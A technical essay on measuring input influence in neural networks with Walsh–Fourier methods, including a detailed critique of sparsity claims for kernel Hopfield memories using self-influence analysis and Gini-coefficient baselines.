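Sampling noise raises the influence estimates. For a ±1 output, the square of a coefficient estimated from M sampled strings is too large by about 1/M on average, even if the true coefficient is zero. With 100 inputs, each input appears in 4,951 terms of degree 3 or less, so with 50,000 strings the noise adds about 0.1 to every influence unless the analyst corrects for it.

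To check how much is missing, Swingler rebuilds the function from the estimated coefficients and measures its root mean squared error against the network on random strings. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error equals the sum of the omitted squared coefficients, plus any error in the estimated ones. So if the root mean squared error is 0.1, the omitted terms contribute at most 0.01 to any one input's squared influence, though they can contribute more to total influence.

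### Searching for large coefficients

A low-degree estimate misses large coefficients of high degree. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, can find these without computing all 2ⁿ coefficients.

The algorithm decides, one input at a time, which inputs belong to a set S. Each branch of the search represents all the sets that agree with the decisions so far, and its weight is the sum of their squared coefficients. The algorithm estimates this weight and drops the branch if the weight is too small for any of those coefficients to be large. Otherwise, it goes on to the next input. For a ±1 output, the weights of all possible branches at any stage add up to 1, so if the algorithm keeps only branches with weight at least θ²/4, it keeps at most 4/θ² of them at each stage.

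To estimate a branch's weight:

1. Draw random values for the undecided inputs.
2. Draw two independent sets of random values for the decided inputs.
3. Run the network on both resulting strings and multiply the two outputs together.
4. Multiply the result by the values, in both strings, of the inputs already placed in S.
5. Average this product over many draws.

If the only decision so far is to include input i, the branch contains every set that includes i, so its weight equals the influence of i. The search therefore begins by measuring influence, and later steps divide that influence among groups of inputs.

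*Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states that, with high probability, the algorithm returns every coefficient of size at least θ and none smaller than θ/2, in a list of length on the order of 1/θ². *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes a version that needs on the order of (n/θ²) · log(n/(δθ)) queries. For n = 100 inputs, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 100,000, but the actual number of queries also depends on an unstated constant factor.

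The coefficients on this list may account for little of the influence. For example, the majority function on 99 inputs has no coefficient larger than 0.081, so a search with θ = 0.2 would return nothing, even though the function's total influence is almost 8.

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) adapts the search to layers inside a network. Its method, Activation Spectroscopy, reduces each neuron in a layer to one of two states and treats one of the network's final scores as a function of those states. The method changes the original algorithm in two ways.

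The first concerns sampling, because random combinations of neuron states may never occur when the network processes real data. The method therefore uses only combinations that do occur and sets the function to zero everywhere else. This changes the function under study. Flipping a neuron can produce a combination that never occurs, and the output then becomes zero even if the network does not depend on that neuron.

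Second, Activation Spectroscopy rejects a neuron if its state correlates with a product of neurons already in the set. Without this change, the search can return large groups that seem to interact but don't, because if two neurons always agree on the data, swapping one for the other leaves the coefficient the same.

Reing and colleagues first tested the method on a function of four inputs, two with influence 0.375 and two with influence 0.625. They report a perfect estimate from the four largest coefficients. The squares of those coefficients add up to only 0.28 for each input in the first pair and 0.53 for each in the second, but the shortfall is the same for every input, so it is easy to correct here. Correction would be harder for a function whose small coefficients contribute more to some inputs than others.

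They then added 96 inputs of pure noise, making 100 in all, and measured the distance between the estimated and true profiles, where 0 means identical. Activation Spectroscopy scored 0.04 with 1,000 samples per estimate and 0.19 with 50. The best competing method, which uses the output's gradient with respect to each input, scored about 0.25 in both cases.

The method also found groups of up to four neurons in one layer of RoBERTa, a language model that was used to classify emotions in text. In a test on 6,400 sentences, altering at least one of the groups changed the classification 32.4% of the time. Judging how important these groups are would also require the rate for randomly chosen groups.

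In another kind of search, the user sets the number of coefficients to keep instead of their minimum size. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) used one on trained networks with 13 and 40 inputs in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of coefficients kept. Like Swingler, they checked the result against the network's outputs on random strings.

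### When nobody can query the function

Sometimes an analyst has a table of past input strings and their outputs but cannot run the function on new strings. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) estimates influence from the recorded data alone. For each input variable, the method finds all pairs of recorded strings that differ only in that variable and calculates the fraction of pairs with different outputs. It uses these estimates to choose a few variables, fits a small logical formula to them, and repeats the process on the remaining errors. The final formula is then converted into a neural network.

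If the data contain no neighbouring pair for an input, its estimated influence is set to zero by convention. The true influence may still be nonzero.

Missing pairs are a serious problem when a network has many inputs. Among T uniformly random n-bit strings, the expected number of pairs that differ only in a given input is about T²/2ⁿ⁺¹. With 20 inputs and 10,000 strings, that is about 48 pairs per input. With 100 inputs, a million strings would almost certainly contain no such pairs. Real data may contain more pairs if the strings resemble one another, but the estimate then describes only the region where the data are concentrated.

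Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove an error bound for an idealized case in which neighbouring pairs arrive independently, each for a randomly chosen input. For functions that depend on at most S of n inputs, the number of pairs required is of order

(n/ε²) · (2^S + S log(en/S) + log(2n/δ))

The factor n appears because each pair gives information about only one input. The 2^S term comes from requiring accurate estimates for every such function at once, which is useful because the algorithm analyses a new function at each stage. A bound for a single fixed function would not include that term. Ordinary data don't arrive as independent pairs, so the bound doesn't apply directly to the method used in practice.

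### What to report with an influence profile

Readers can interpret or reproduce an influence profile only if they know:

- which output it describes
- whether it uses the output's sign or its real value
- how the analyst drew the input strings
- how many strings the analyst used for each input
- how many separately trained networks the analyst measured

Tamamori reports the profile of a single target neuron, but does not give the input distribution or the number of samples used to estimate influence. Without the number of samples, readers can't work out the estimate's error, its detection limit, or how much sampling noise affects the profile's Gini coefficient.

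The influences in this memory could depend strongly on the input distribution. A uniformly random state disagrees with a typical stored pattern at about 50 of the 100 neurons, which gives a similarity of about 0.018. A state that disagrees with one stored pattern at only 10 neurons has a similarity of 0.45 to that pattern, about 25 times its similarity to a typical other pattern. When the memory is close to recalling a pattern, that pattern therefore has far more weight in the potential than the others, and the influences may differ from those on random states. The paired-flip method can measure influences in both cases because it works with any input distribution.

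Sampling more strings reduces the sampling error for one network but does not measure how much influence profiles vary between networks. To measure that variation, an analyst has to train several networks and report the spread of the results. For a memory, each network has to be trained on new random patterns.

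## Separating a neuron's influence on itself from the influence of other neurons

In a recurrent network, the outputs of one step are the inputs of the next, so neuron j can appear in its own influence profile. Self-influence is the influence of neuron j's present state on its own next state, and cross-influence is the influence of another neuron's present state on neuron j's next state. In the kernel memory, self-influence dominates the profile. Tamamori omits it from the published plot to isolate the couplings between neurons. Whether this omission isolates them depends on where the self-influence comes from.

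Researchers who trace a model's predictions back to its training data use "self-influence" to mean how much a training example affects the model's loss on that same example. Here, self-influence is a property of one of the memory's 100 inputs, not of one of the 300 stored patterns, which are its training examples.

### The Hopfield network and its kernel version

A Hopfield network is an associative memory in which each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' states. A state that no longer changes is a fixed point. A pattern is stored if it is a fixed point that attracts nearby states, so that a corrupted copy turns back into the original. The classical Hebbian rule sets the weight between two neurons by adding up the products of their bits over all the stored patterns. With this rule, a network of 100 neurons can store only about 14 random patterns.

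Tamamori (2025), in *Kernel Logistic Regression Learning for High-Capacity Hopfield Networks*, treats each neuron as a separate classifier. For neuron j, each stored pattern ξ^μ is a training input, and the pattern's own bit j is the target. Written for neuron j, the potential given earlier is

h_j(s) = Σ_μ α_μj K(s, ξ^μ), with K(s, ξ) = exp(−γ‖s − ξ‖²)

where α_μj is neuron j's dual variable for pattern μ. The similarity score K is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and a larger γ makes it fall off faster with distance.

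Training is by logistic regression. Let t_μ be 1 if the target bit is +1 and 0 if it is −1, and let y_μ = 1/(1 + e^(−h_j(ξ^μ))) be the probability that the neuron assigns to +1. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ_μ [t_μ ln y_μ + (1 − t_μ) ln(1 − y_μ)] + (λ/2) αᵀKα

In the last term, K is the matrix of similarities between stored patterns, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large potentials. With λ = 0.01 and 200 steps of gradient descent, Tamamori's network of 500 neurons recalled all 750 patterns. A linear version of logistic regression failed completely by 475 patterns.

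The value γ = 0.02 in the quantization study comes from the "Ridge of Optimization", a band of kernel widths and storage loads where a gradient-based measure of the stored patterns' stability peaks. Tamamori (2025) named this regime in *Self-organization and spectral mechanism of attractor landscapes in high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks*.

### Copying solves the training task but repairs nothing

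The linear rules in the 2025 letter leave out self-connections. The Hebbian weight from a neuron to itself is zero, and linear logistic regression predicts bit j from the other N − 1 bits. The kernel formula compares the whole state with the whole pattern, including bit j, the bit to be predicted. A neuron that returned s_j would therefore classify any set of stored patterns correctly.

A neuron that only copies its present state would be useless for recall. If every neuron did this, all 2^N states would be fixed points and a corrupted pattern would stay corrupted. To repair a flipped bit, neuron j must output the opposite of its present state. Only the states of the other neurons indicate when it should do so, so error correction depends on cross-influence. According to *Storing overlapping associative memories on latent manifolds in low-rank spiking networks* (2024), researchers commonly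 remove self-connections from Hopfield networks because earlier work found that they harm the dynamics.

Rocchi, Saad and Tantari (2017), in *High storage capacity in the Hopfield model with auto-interactions*, studied Hebbian networks that keep their self-connections. Every pattern adds +1 to a neuron's weight on itself, because a bit times itself is always 1, while the weight between two different neurons is a sum of random signs. Before any rescaling, the self-weight therefore grows in proportion to the number of patterns P, and the other weights grow only as √P. When P is much larger than the number of neurons, the stored patterns become fixed points, but random states are likely to be fixed points too. If one neuron is flipped in a network of 100 neurons and 300 patterns, their formula gives a probability of 0.88 that it stays wrong after one update. With 3,000 patterns, it almost always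 stays wrong.

Tamamori's kernel memory repairs errors, so the trained potential must do more than copy each neuron's current state. In the quantization study, recall from states with 20% of their bits flipped ended with more than 85% of bits correct, whereas pure copying would have left 80% correct. *Efficient event-driven retrieval in high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks* (Tamamori, 2026) used a narrower kernel, with γ = 0.1, and its networks of 100 neurons storing up to 3,000 patterns recovered the exact pattern in every trial from states with 10% of bits flipped.

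In a related experiment, Tamamori (2026), in *Geometric and dynamical analysis of attractor boundaries and storage limits*, trained networks to output the next pattern in a repeating sequence instead of the present one. In a random sequence, a neuron's next bit is independent of its present bit, so copying the present bit doesn't help. With 100 neurons and γ = 0.02, the networks reproduced sequences of 1,600 patterns but failed at 1,700. Kernel potentials can therefore store many patterns without copying. The influence profile of a sequence memory would be a natural control for that of an ordinary memory.

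### The Walsh expansion of the kernel

To find how much of the potential is copying, we can expand the kernel in products of inputs. For two strings of ±1 values, the squared distance ‖s − ξ‖² equals 2N − 2(s₁ξ₁ + … + s_Nξ_N). Tamamori (2026), in *Information Geometric Self-Organization at the Edge of Stability*, uses this identity to write the kernel in terms of the inner product of two patterns. It also turns the kernel into a product with one factor for each neuron:

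K(s, ξ) = e^(−2γN) · Π_i e^(2γ sᵢξᵢ)

Since sᵢξᵢ is +1 or −1, each factor e^(2γ sᵢξᵢ) equals cosh(2γ) + sᵢξᵢ sinh(2γ), or cosh(2γ) · (1 + sᵢξᵢ tanh(2γ)). Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each subset S of the neurons, and the Walsh coefficient of χ_S(s) is

e^(−2γN) · cosh(2γ)^N · tanh(2γ)^|S| · χ_S(ξ)

where χ_S(ξ) is the product of the pattern's bits in S. Apart from that sign, the coefficient depends only on the number of inputs in S. Yang and Salman prove a general version of this. For any kernel that depends only on the inner product of two ±1 strings, every product χ_S is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue depends only on |S|.

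With N = 100 and γ = 0.02, the factor A shared by all the terms is about 0.0198, and τ = tanh(2γ) is about 0.040. Each additional input in S makes the coefficient 25 times smaller, though there are more possible sets. The similarity to one stored pattern has 92% of its variance on degree 1 and 7% on degree 2, so over random states it is nearly a weighted sum of the inputs.

The potential adds up these similarities, weighted by the dual variables:

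ĥ_j(S) = A τ^|S| Σ_μ α_μj χ_S(ξ^μ)

For the copying term, S contains only j, and the sum becomes Σ_μ α_μj ξ_j^μ. Its size depends on whether the dual variables have the same signs as the target bits.

### Why each dual variable has the sign of its target bit

The 2025 letter gives the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron j's dual variables as K(y − t + λα). At a minimum the gradient is zero. Iatropoulos, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *Kernel Memory Networks*, note that the matrix K is invertible for a family of kernels that includes this one, provided the stored patterns are all different. The expression in brackets must then be zero as well, so

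α_μj = (t_μ − y_μ)/λ

At an exact optimum, every dual variable has the same sign as its target bit. This is because t_μ is 1 when the target bit is +1 and 0 when it is −1, while the probability y_μ always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The condition also determines the size of each dual variable. Tamamori reports dual variables clustered near +3 and −3. The quantization study does not state λ, but at the companion papers' value of 0.01, a dual variable of size 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.97 for the neuron's target bit.

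The sign rule depends on the training method:

- **Stopping early.** Gradient descent stops after a few hundred steps and only approaches the optimum. For the analysis in *Information Geometric Self-Organization* that needed an exact minimum, Tamamori used a different optimiser.
- **A different penalty.** The training algorithm printed in *Efficient event-driven retrieval* has λα in the gradient where the paper's stated loss would give λKα. Setting that gradient to zero gives α = K(t − y)/λ, which mixes the errors on different patterns and so does not guarantee the signs.
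- **A different loss.** Tamamori (2025), in *Quantitative attractor analysis of high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks*, also trained memories by kernel ridge regression, which fits the potential itself to +1 or −1. There the dual variable is proportional to the target minus the potential, so it has the wrong sign whenever the potential overshoots.

A few wrong signs would not change the result much. If a random 10% of the dual variables had the wrong sign, the copying sum would fall by 20%.

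### A worked example: 900 against 52

The following calculation is idealised and uses values that Tamamori did not measure. Let N = 100, P = 300 and γ = 0.02, and suppose that every dual variable has magnitude 3 and the same sign as its target bit. Suppose also that neuron j is +1 in exactly half of the patterns, so the constant term of the potential is zero.

In the copying term, each pattern contributes α_μj ξ_j^μ = +3, because α_μj and ξ_j^μ always have the same sign. The 300 contributions add up to 900. For another neuron i, each contribution is 3ξ_j^μ ξ_i^μ, which is +3 or −3 at random. Their sum is a random walk of 300 steps, with a typical size of 3√300, or about 52.

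Both sums have the same factor Aτ in front, so it does not affect the sign. Leaving out the small terms of degree 2 and above, neuron j takes the sign of

900 s_j + R

where R is the sum of the other 99 terms. On random states, R has mean zero and standard deviation 52√99, or about 517.

Flipping s_j changes the sign when R lies between −900 and +900, which is within 1.74 standard deviations of zero. If R is normally distributed, the probability of this, which is the neuron's self-influence, is about 0.92.

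Flipping another neuron changes the sign of the whole potential only when that potential is close to zero, which requires R to be near +900 or −900. The density of R there is 22% of its peak value. The average size of a cross term is about 41, compared with a root mean square of 52. The average probability that flipping another neuron changes the sign is about 0.014.

The other 99 neurons have a combined influence of about 1.4 on neuron j, more than neuron j has on itself. A neuron can therefore have a large influence on itself and still depend substantially on many other neurons in the network.

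The self-influence estimate depends on the assumption about the constant term. In a random set of 300 patterns, a neuron typically has about 17 more bits of one sign than of the other. If the dual variables are equal in size, the constant sum would then be about 52. This sum has no factor of τ, so it is equivalent to an offset of 1,300 on the scale where the copying term is 900, which would reduce self-influence to about 0.22.

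Training partly counteracts this offset. The offset makes the rarer bit harder to fit, so the errors on patterns with that bit grow, which increases their dual variables and moves the sum back towards zero. A linear approximation to the stationarity condition suggests that about a fifth of the offset remains, or roughly 250. Self-influence would then be about 0.88 and the average cross-influence about 0.017.

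### The same neuron near a stored pattern

The 0.92 applies to uniformly random states, which are far from every stored pattern. When the state is a stored pattern, its similarity to that pattern is 1, so the pattern contributes 3 to the potential in the direction of its own bit j. The copying tendency of the other 299 patterns adds 299 × 3 × Aτ, or about 0.71. The rest of their contribution is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.43.

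If we flip neuron j alone, the stored pattern's contribution falls from 3 to 2.77, and the 0.71 now opposes the correct state. The total still favors the correct state by 2.06, almost five standard deviations from zero. The neuron therefore returns to its correct state, and its self-influence at a stored pattern is close to zero.

This protection weakens as more neurons are wrong. When m neurons are wrong, including neuron j, the stored pattern contributes 3e^(−0.08m), which drops below 0.71 at about m = 18. In this idealised model, the first update corrects about 93% of the wrong neurons when there are 10 and about 40% when there are 20.

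The penalty in the loss helps to explain why training doesn't settle for copying alone. Written in Walsh coefficients, the penalty is

(λ/2) αᵀKα = (λ/2) Σ_S ĥ_j(S)²/(A τ^|S|)

The single-input term has a small kernel coefficient, about 0.0008, so making the term large incurs a large penalty. At a stored pattern, the idealised potential is about 3 + 0.71, or 3.7. With λ = 0.01, reaching 3.7 by copying alone would incur a penalty of about 86, compared with about 17 for the solution with dual variables of size 3. Copying fits the training data, but with this kernel, relying mainly on similarity to whole patterns incurs a smaller penalty.

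### What leaving out the self-influence bar does not remove

Leaving neuron j out of a plot removes one number and changes none of the others. The squared influence of another neuron i on the potential has two parts:

Infᵢ(h_j) = [sum of ĥ_j(S)² over sets with i but not j] + [sum of ĥ_j(S)² over sets with both i and j]

The terms in the second part describe how the effect of neuron i depends on the state of neuron j, and they remain in neuron i's bar. In the worked example they are negligible, about 0.16% of the first part, because adding j to a set multiplies the squared coefficient by τ² on average.

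Tamamori counts changes in the sign of the potential, however, and the sign behaves very differently. In the example, the next state depends on R as follows:

- If R is above 900, the next state is +1.
- If R is below −900, the next state is −1.
- If R is in between, the neuron copies s_j.

Flipping neuron i can change the output only if it moves R across one of the two boundaries, and each crossing changes the output for only one value of s_j. At the boundary near R = 900, for instance, the output changes if s_j = −1 but stays +1 if s_j = +1.

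Let f₊ and f₋ be the output with s_j set to +1 and −1. The Walsh terms without s_j sum to (f₊ + f₋)/2, and those with s_j sum to s_j(f₊ − f₋)/2. When only one of f₊ and f₋ changes, both sums change by the same amount, up to sign. Half of each cross-influence therefore comes from terms that contain s_j, although the potential has almost no such terms.

The copying term also makes the cross-influences smaller. Without it, the sign would depend only on R, and the average cross-influence would be about 0.064 instead of 0.014. For any fixed s_j, the copying term acts as a constant offset of 900 or −900, so the offset factor given earlier, e^(−b²/2σ²), is 0.22.

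The copying term hardly changes the relative sizes of the cross-influences, but it reduces their absolute sizes, so an analyst needs more samples. Observing 100 output changes for an average neuron takes about 7,100 random states with the copying term and about 1,600 without it.

### Conditioning on the neuron's state, or retraining without it

An analyst can also condition on s_j, which means fixing it at +1, measuring the influence of every other neuron, and then repeating the measurement with s_j fixed at −1. This does not undo the suppression, because the ordinary influence is exactly the average of the two results:

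Infᵢ(f) = ½ Infᵢ(f₊) + ½ Infᵢ(f₋)

Conditioning on the neuron's own state, s_j, can reveal asymmetry that the combined profile would hide. In the worked example, the average cross-influence is 0.014 in both states. With a remaining offset of +250, however, it is about 0.005 when s_j = +1 and 0.029 when s_j = −1, so other neurons can change this neuron much more easily when s_j = −1.

The analyst can remove the copying term from a trained network by averaging the potential over both values of s_j and then taking the sign. Averaging deletes every Walsh term that contains s_j and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, this raises the average cross-influence to 0.064. This value describes a function built from the trained dual variables, which differs from the function the network uses to update its neurons.

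Retraining the network without self-connections removes each neuron's own state from its input. Iatropoulos and colleagues derive update rules for memories with and without these connections. For kernels that depend only on the inner product, as the RBF kernel does on ±1 strings, their rule without self-connections compares the state and the pattern only at the other N − 1 neurons. A neuron trained this way cannot copy its own state, so its self-influence is exactly zero.

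Each neuron then needs its own kernel matrix, because each leaves out a different bit. These matrices are easy to compute from the original one. With γ = 0.02, removing bit j leaves the similarity between two patterns unchanged if they agree at that bit and multiplies it by e^0.08, or about 1.08, if they disagree. Training still has to find new dual variables for every neuron.

| Method | Dual variables | Average cross-influence in the worked example |
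|---|---|---|
| Leave out the self-influence bar | as trained | 0.014 |
| Condition on s_j | as trained | 0.014 for either value of s_j |
| Average the potential over s_j, then take the sign | as trained | 0.064 |
| Retrain without s_j | new | about 0.064, if the new dual variables are also equal in size |

Only the first two methods describe the memory that Tamamori trained. Retraining gives a different memory, which may rely on other neurons to a different extent because it can no longer use the neuron's own state. If the retrained and original memories have similar relative cross-influences, the shape of the original profile does not depend on copying.

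## Is the measured influence profile sparse?

Tamamori's evidence that the kernel memory computes a sparse function is the influence profile of a single target neuron, measured at a load of 3.0 stored patterns per neuron. The profile excludes self-influence and gives the influence of each of the other 99 neurons.

Tamamori compared L2 regularization, which penalises squared parameters, with L1 regularization, which penalises their absolute values and tends to set some of them to zero. The Gini coefficient of the 99 influences, which measures how unequal they are, was about 0.305 under L2 and 0.347 under L1.

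Tamamori reads both profiles as sparse, with a denser tail of small influences under L2, and describes the network as "effectively performing feature selection". The contrast with the parameters supports this reading. The trained dual variables cluster near +3 and −3, so the Gini coefficient of their absolute values would be close to 0. The influences are clearly less equal, even under L2, which doesn't favour zeros. If training selects a small set of critical inputs and spreads information about them across all 300 dual variables, that would explain why the memory tolerates coarse rounding but not pruning. Tamamori suggests the same principle may hold for neural computation in general.

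The argument depends on whether a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is high enough to count as sparse.

### What the Gini coefficient measures

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income or wealth. It equals the average absolute difference between two values drawn at random, with replacement, from the list, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if all values are equal and 1 − 1/n if only one of n values is nonzero.

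The list 1, 1, 2, 3, 10 has a mean of 3.4. The absolute differences between the values in each of its ten pairs add up to 40. Drawing two values with replacement gives 25 equally likely ordered pairs, in which each of these differences appears twice, so the average difference is 80/25, or 3.2. Dividing this by twice the mean gives a Gini coefficient of 3.2/6.8, or 0.47.

The Gini coefficient can also be defined using the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the smallest 10% of the values, the smallest 20%, and so on. The curve is a straight diagonal if all the values are equal and lies below that diagonal otherwise. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

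Tamamori cites Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, for this choice of index. They tested fifteen measures against six requirements:

- Moving some of a large value to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- Multiplying every value by the same factor leaves it unchanged.
- Adding the same amount to every value lowers it.
- Duplicating the whole list leaves it unchanged.
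- Making one value large enough, and then larger still, raises it.
- Adding zeros to the list raises it.

Only the Gini coefficient passed all six tests. Hoyer's measure failed only the duplication test, which doesn't matter when every list has the same length, so it would have suited the 99 influences just as well.

The second requirement is useful here because a neuron's tendency to copy its own state shrinks all the cross-influences by roughly the same factor, which leaves their Gini coefficient almost unchanged. But the coefficient doesn't measure absolute size, so a set of ninety-nine influences of 0.5 and a set of ninety-nine influences of 0.0001 both have a Gini coefficient of 0.

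In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already applied the coefficient to attributions, which are scores for how much each of a network's inputs contributed to a particular prediction. They found that training on deliberately perturbed examples made the attributions more unequal than ordinary training did. The claim that the function is sparse requires a threshold for sparsity, whereas this comparison and Tamamori's comparison of L1 with L2 do not.

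### How much influence a few neurons could hold

The Gini coefficient limits how much of the total any small group can hold. Suppose the most influential fraction u of the neurons holds a share f of the influence. The Lorenz curve then passes through a point that lies f − u below the diagonal. Because the curve is convex, the area between it and the diagonal is at least that of a triangle with half this height as its area, so the Gini coefficient is at least f − u. Rearranged, this gives

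f ≤ u + G

Ten neurons are 10.1% of the 99, so under L2 the ten most influential can account for at most 10.1% + 30.5% = 40.6% of the cross-influence. Under L1 the limit is 44.8%. In both cases, the other 89 neurons account for more than half.

The same inequality implies that accounting for 90% of the cross-influence takes at least 59 neurons under L2 and at least 55 under L1. These bounds depend only on the reported coefficients, not on assumptions about the kernel, the training or the patterns.

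A plot could still look concentrated. If ten neurons each had six times the influence of each of the other 89, their bars would stand out, but the Gini coefficient would be only about 0.30 and the other 89 neurons would account for about 60% of the influence. Tamamori's description of a few strong influences with a tail of weaker ones is compatible with this profile, but a neuron with such a profile depends on more than a few inputs.

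We would expect a sparse profile to have a much higher Gini coefficient. If k of n inputs have equal influence and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − k/n. A function that depended equally on ten of the 99 neurons would score about 0.90. A score of 0.305 corresponds to equal dependence on 69 of the 99, and 0.347 to about 65.

### What a neuron with no preference would score

Unequal influences are evidence of selection only if they would not arise by chance. Tamamori doesn't compare the profile with a null model of a neuron that does no selecting. The baselines below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from Tamamori's experiments.

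A simple baseline is a list of values spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The average difference between two of them is a third of the maximum and their mean is half the maximum, so their Gini coefficient is 1/3. This already lies between Tamamori's two values.

A second baseline uses the structure of the potential. In the idealised example from the previous section, the first-degree coefficient of another neuron is proportional to a sum of 300 terms, each +3 or −3 at random, so it is approximately normally distributed. If the potential were exactly a weighted sum, the influences would be proportional to the absolute values of these coefficients. The baseline is therefore the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of normally distributed numbers.

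Let X and Y be two independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let M be the average of the larger of |X| and |Y|, and m the average of the smaller. The average absolute difference between |X| and |Y| is M − m, and twice the mean of |X| is M + m, so the Gini coefficient of the absolute values is (M − m)/(M + m).

The difference between |X| and |Y| always equals the smaller of |X + Y| and |X − Y|. The sum X + Y and the difference X − Y are themselves independent normal variables, with a spread √2 times as large. Therefore M − m = √2 · m, and

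G = √2/(2 + √2) = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

A neuron with 99 random weights, not systematically larger for any input, would therefore score about 0.41. Both of Tamamori's profiles are more equal than that neuron's.

The potential is close to a weighted sum, but not exactly one. Among the terms that involve other neurons, those of degree 2 and above have about 8% as much squared weight as the first-degree terms. But a product of two inputs contributes to the influence of both, so the higher-degree terms add about 17% to an input's average squared influence.

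This matters most for neurons whose first-degree coefficient is close to zero. Flipping such a neuron still changes the potential, by an amount that depends on the states of the other neurons. If we treat that amount as normally distributed, a neuron with a first-degree coefficient of exactly zero has about 38% of the average influence. Raising the smallest influences makes the profile more equal, and a numerical calculation gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.41.

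| Profile of 99 influences | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0 |
| Tamamori, L2 | 0.305 |
| Random signs, kernel potential | 0.33 |
| Spread evenly from zero to a maximum | 0.33 |
| Tamamori, L1 | 0.347 |
| Random signs, exact weighted sum | 0.41 |
| 50 equal, 49 zero | 0.49 |
| 10 equal, 89 zero | 0.90 |

With only 99 influences, the coefficient would vary by chance between neurons, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Tamamori's L2 value is a little more than one standard deviation below 0.33, and the L1 value is a little less than one above it. We would expect values like these if no input had a special role in the neuron.

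This holds even if the dual variables differ in size. If many of them contribute, their sums are still close to normal, and the higher-degree terms grow or shrink in proportion. Feature selection also isn't needed to explain why nearly equal dual variables occur with unequal influences, because adding 300 equal numbers with random signs produces unequal sums.

The baseline of 0.33 assumes uniformly random states. Tamamori may not have used such states, and states near a stored pattern could produce a different baseline. The limits on what ten neurons can hold apply to the measured profile whichever states were used.

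### Whether the difference between L1 and L2 is real

The L1 profile scores 0.042 higher than the L2 profile. For two unrelated neurons with no preference among their inputs, the difference in scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so a gap of this size would not be unusual. If both profiles describe the same neuron in networks that store the same patterns, chance differences should be smaller, and the gap would be better evidence of a real effect. Comparing the two penalties across all 100 neurons would settle whether the effect is real.

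A real difference would not make either profile sparse. L1 also acts on the dual variables, which belong to stored patterns rather than inputs, so it need not remove any inputs. Chalasani and colleagues found that the effect of L1 on inputs depends on the kind of model. In logistic regression, where each weight belongs to one input, L1 made the attributions almost as sparse as training on perturbed examples did, but it was much less effective in convolutional networks for images.

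### How sampling noise changes the coefficient

Even if all the true influences are equal, the counts of output changes will differ by chance, so the Gini coefficient will be above zero.

When influences are small, each count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare events. If the mean count is m, the standard deviation is √m. The average absolute difference between two such counts is about 2√m/√π, and dividing by twice the mean gives

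G ≈ 1/√(πm)

In the idealised example, the average cross-influence is 0.014, so 1,000 random states would produce an average of m = 14 output changes per neuron. At that average, the approximation gives a Gini coefficient of 0.15 from noise alone, within about 1% of the exact formula for Poisson counts in *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (Vila and Saulo, 2025). With about 240 states, the average would be a little over three, and noise alone could produce a coefficient of 0.30.

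These figures apply when the analyst draws separate random states for each neuron. If all neurons share the same states, their counts tend to rise and fall together, so they differ less. For a majority-like function, sharing states reduces the coefficient due to noise by a factor of √2, from 0.15 to about 0.11 at m = 14.

Measuring more neurons doesn't remove this effect. Hurley and Rickard drew larger and larger sets of Poisson counts with a mean of 5 and found that the Gini coefficient settled at a constant, which is about 0.25 according to the formula. Lowering the coefficient requires more flips per neuron.

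Sampling noise usually makes a profile look less equal than it is, so the true coefficients are probably lower than the reported ones. If the counts averaged 14 and came from separate states, a measured value of 0.305 would suggest a true value of roughly 0.27. Noise is also unlikely to hide a sparse profile, because a neuron with no influence never changes the output, so its count is zero however many states the analyst samples.

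The formula for the coefficient has variants too, but they make little difference here. Vila and Saulo average over pairs of distinct values, which multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). With 99 influences, this would change 0.305 to 0.308.

Tamamori doesn't report the number of states, so readers can't correct for noise. The influence results also lack a measure of variation between neurons or networks, although the recall results include standard deviations over ten trials. In an appendix, Tamamori repeats the compression experiments at a load of 2.0, finds the same robustness to rounding and sensitivity to pruning, and concludes that "sparse function, dense representation" holds there too. But those experiments test only the parameters, so they provide no new evidence about which inputs the function depends on.

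### Random patterns give the network little to select

In feature selection, a model uses only the inputs that carry information about its target. Tamamori's patterns consist of independent random bits, so no neuron's bit carries systematic information about any other's.

In a finite set of patterns, some neurons are related by chance. Over 300 patterns, two neurons' bits agree 150 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. Among 99 neurons, the one most closely related to the target will typically agree or disagree with it on about 174 patterns. In the idealised example, a neuron's first-degree coefficient is proportional to its number of agreements minus its number of disagreements, so the most influential neurons should be those with the strongest chance relationships to the target. Anyone with the stored patterns could test this by comparing these counts with the measured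 influences.

If the prediction is right, the influence profile depends on which patterns were stored, and a new random set would give a different list of influential neurons. The relationships between individual neurons and the target bit are also weak. A vote of the ten most closely related neurons, weighted by the strength of each relationship, would predict the target bit correctly on only about 65% of the stored patterns.

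A sparse function is possible even when the patterns are random. Twenty bits have about a million possible combinations, so 20 neurons are nearly always enough to distinguish 300 random patterns. A memory could use those 20 bits to identify the pattern and then look up the target bit. But almost any other 20 neurons would work equally well, so we couldn't infer from the choice which inputs were informative.

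Tamamori's other work on these networks suggests that they don't make this kind of selection. Tamamori's study of attractor boundaries and storage limits describes the kernel network as an exemplar-based memory, which gives each stored pattern its own region of attraction instead of merging similar patterns into a general concept. The network measures how closely a state resembles each pattern by counting mismatches over all 100 neurons, with every mismatch weighted equally.

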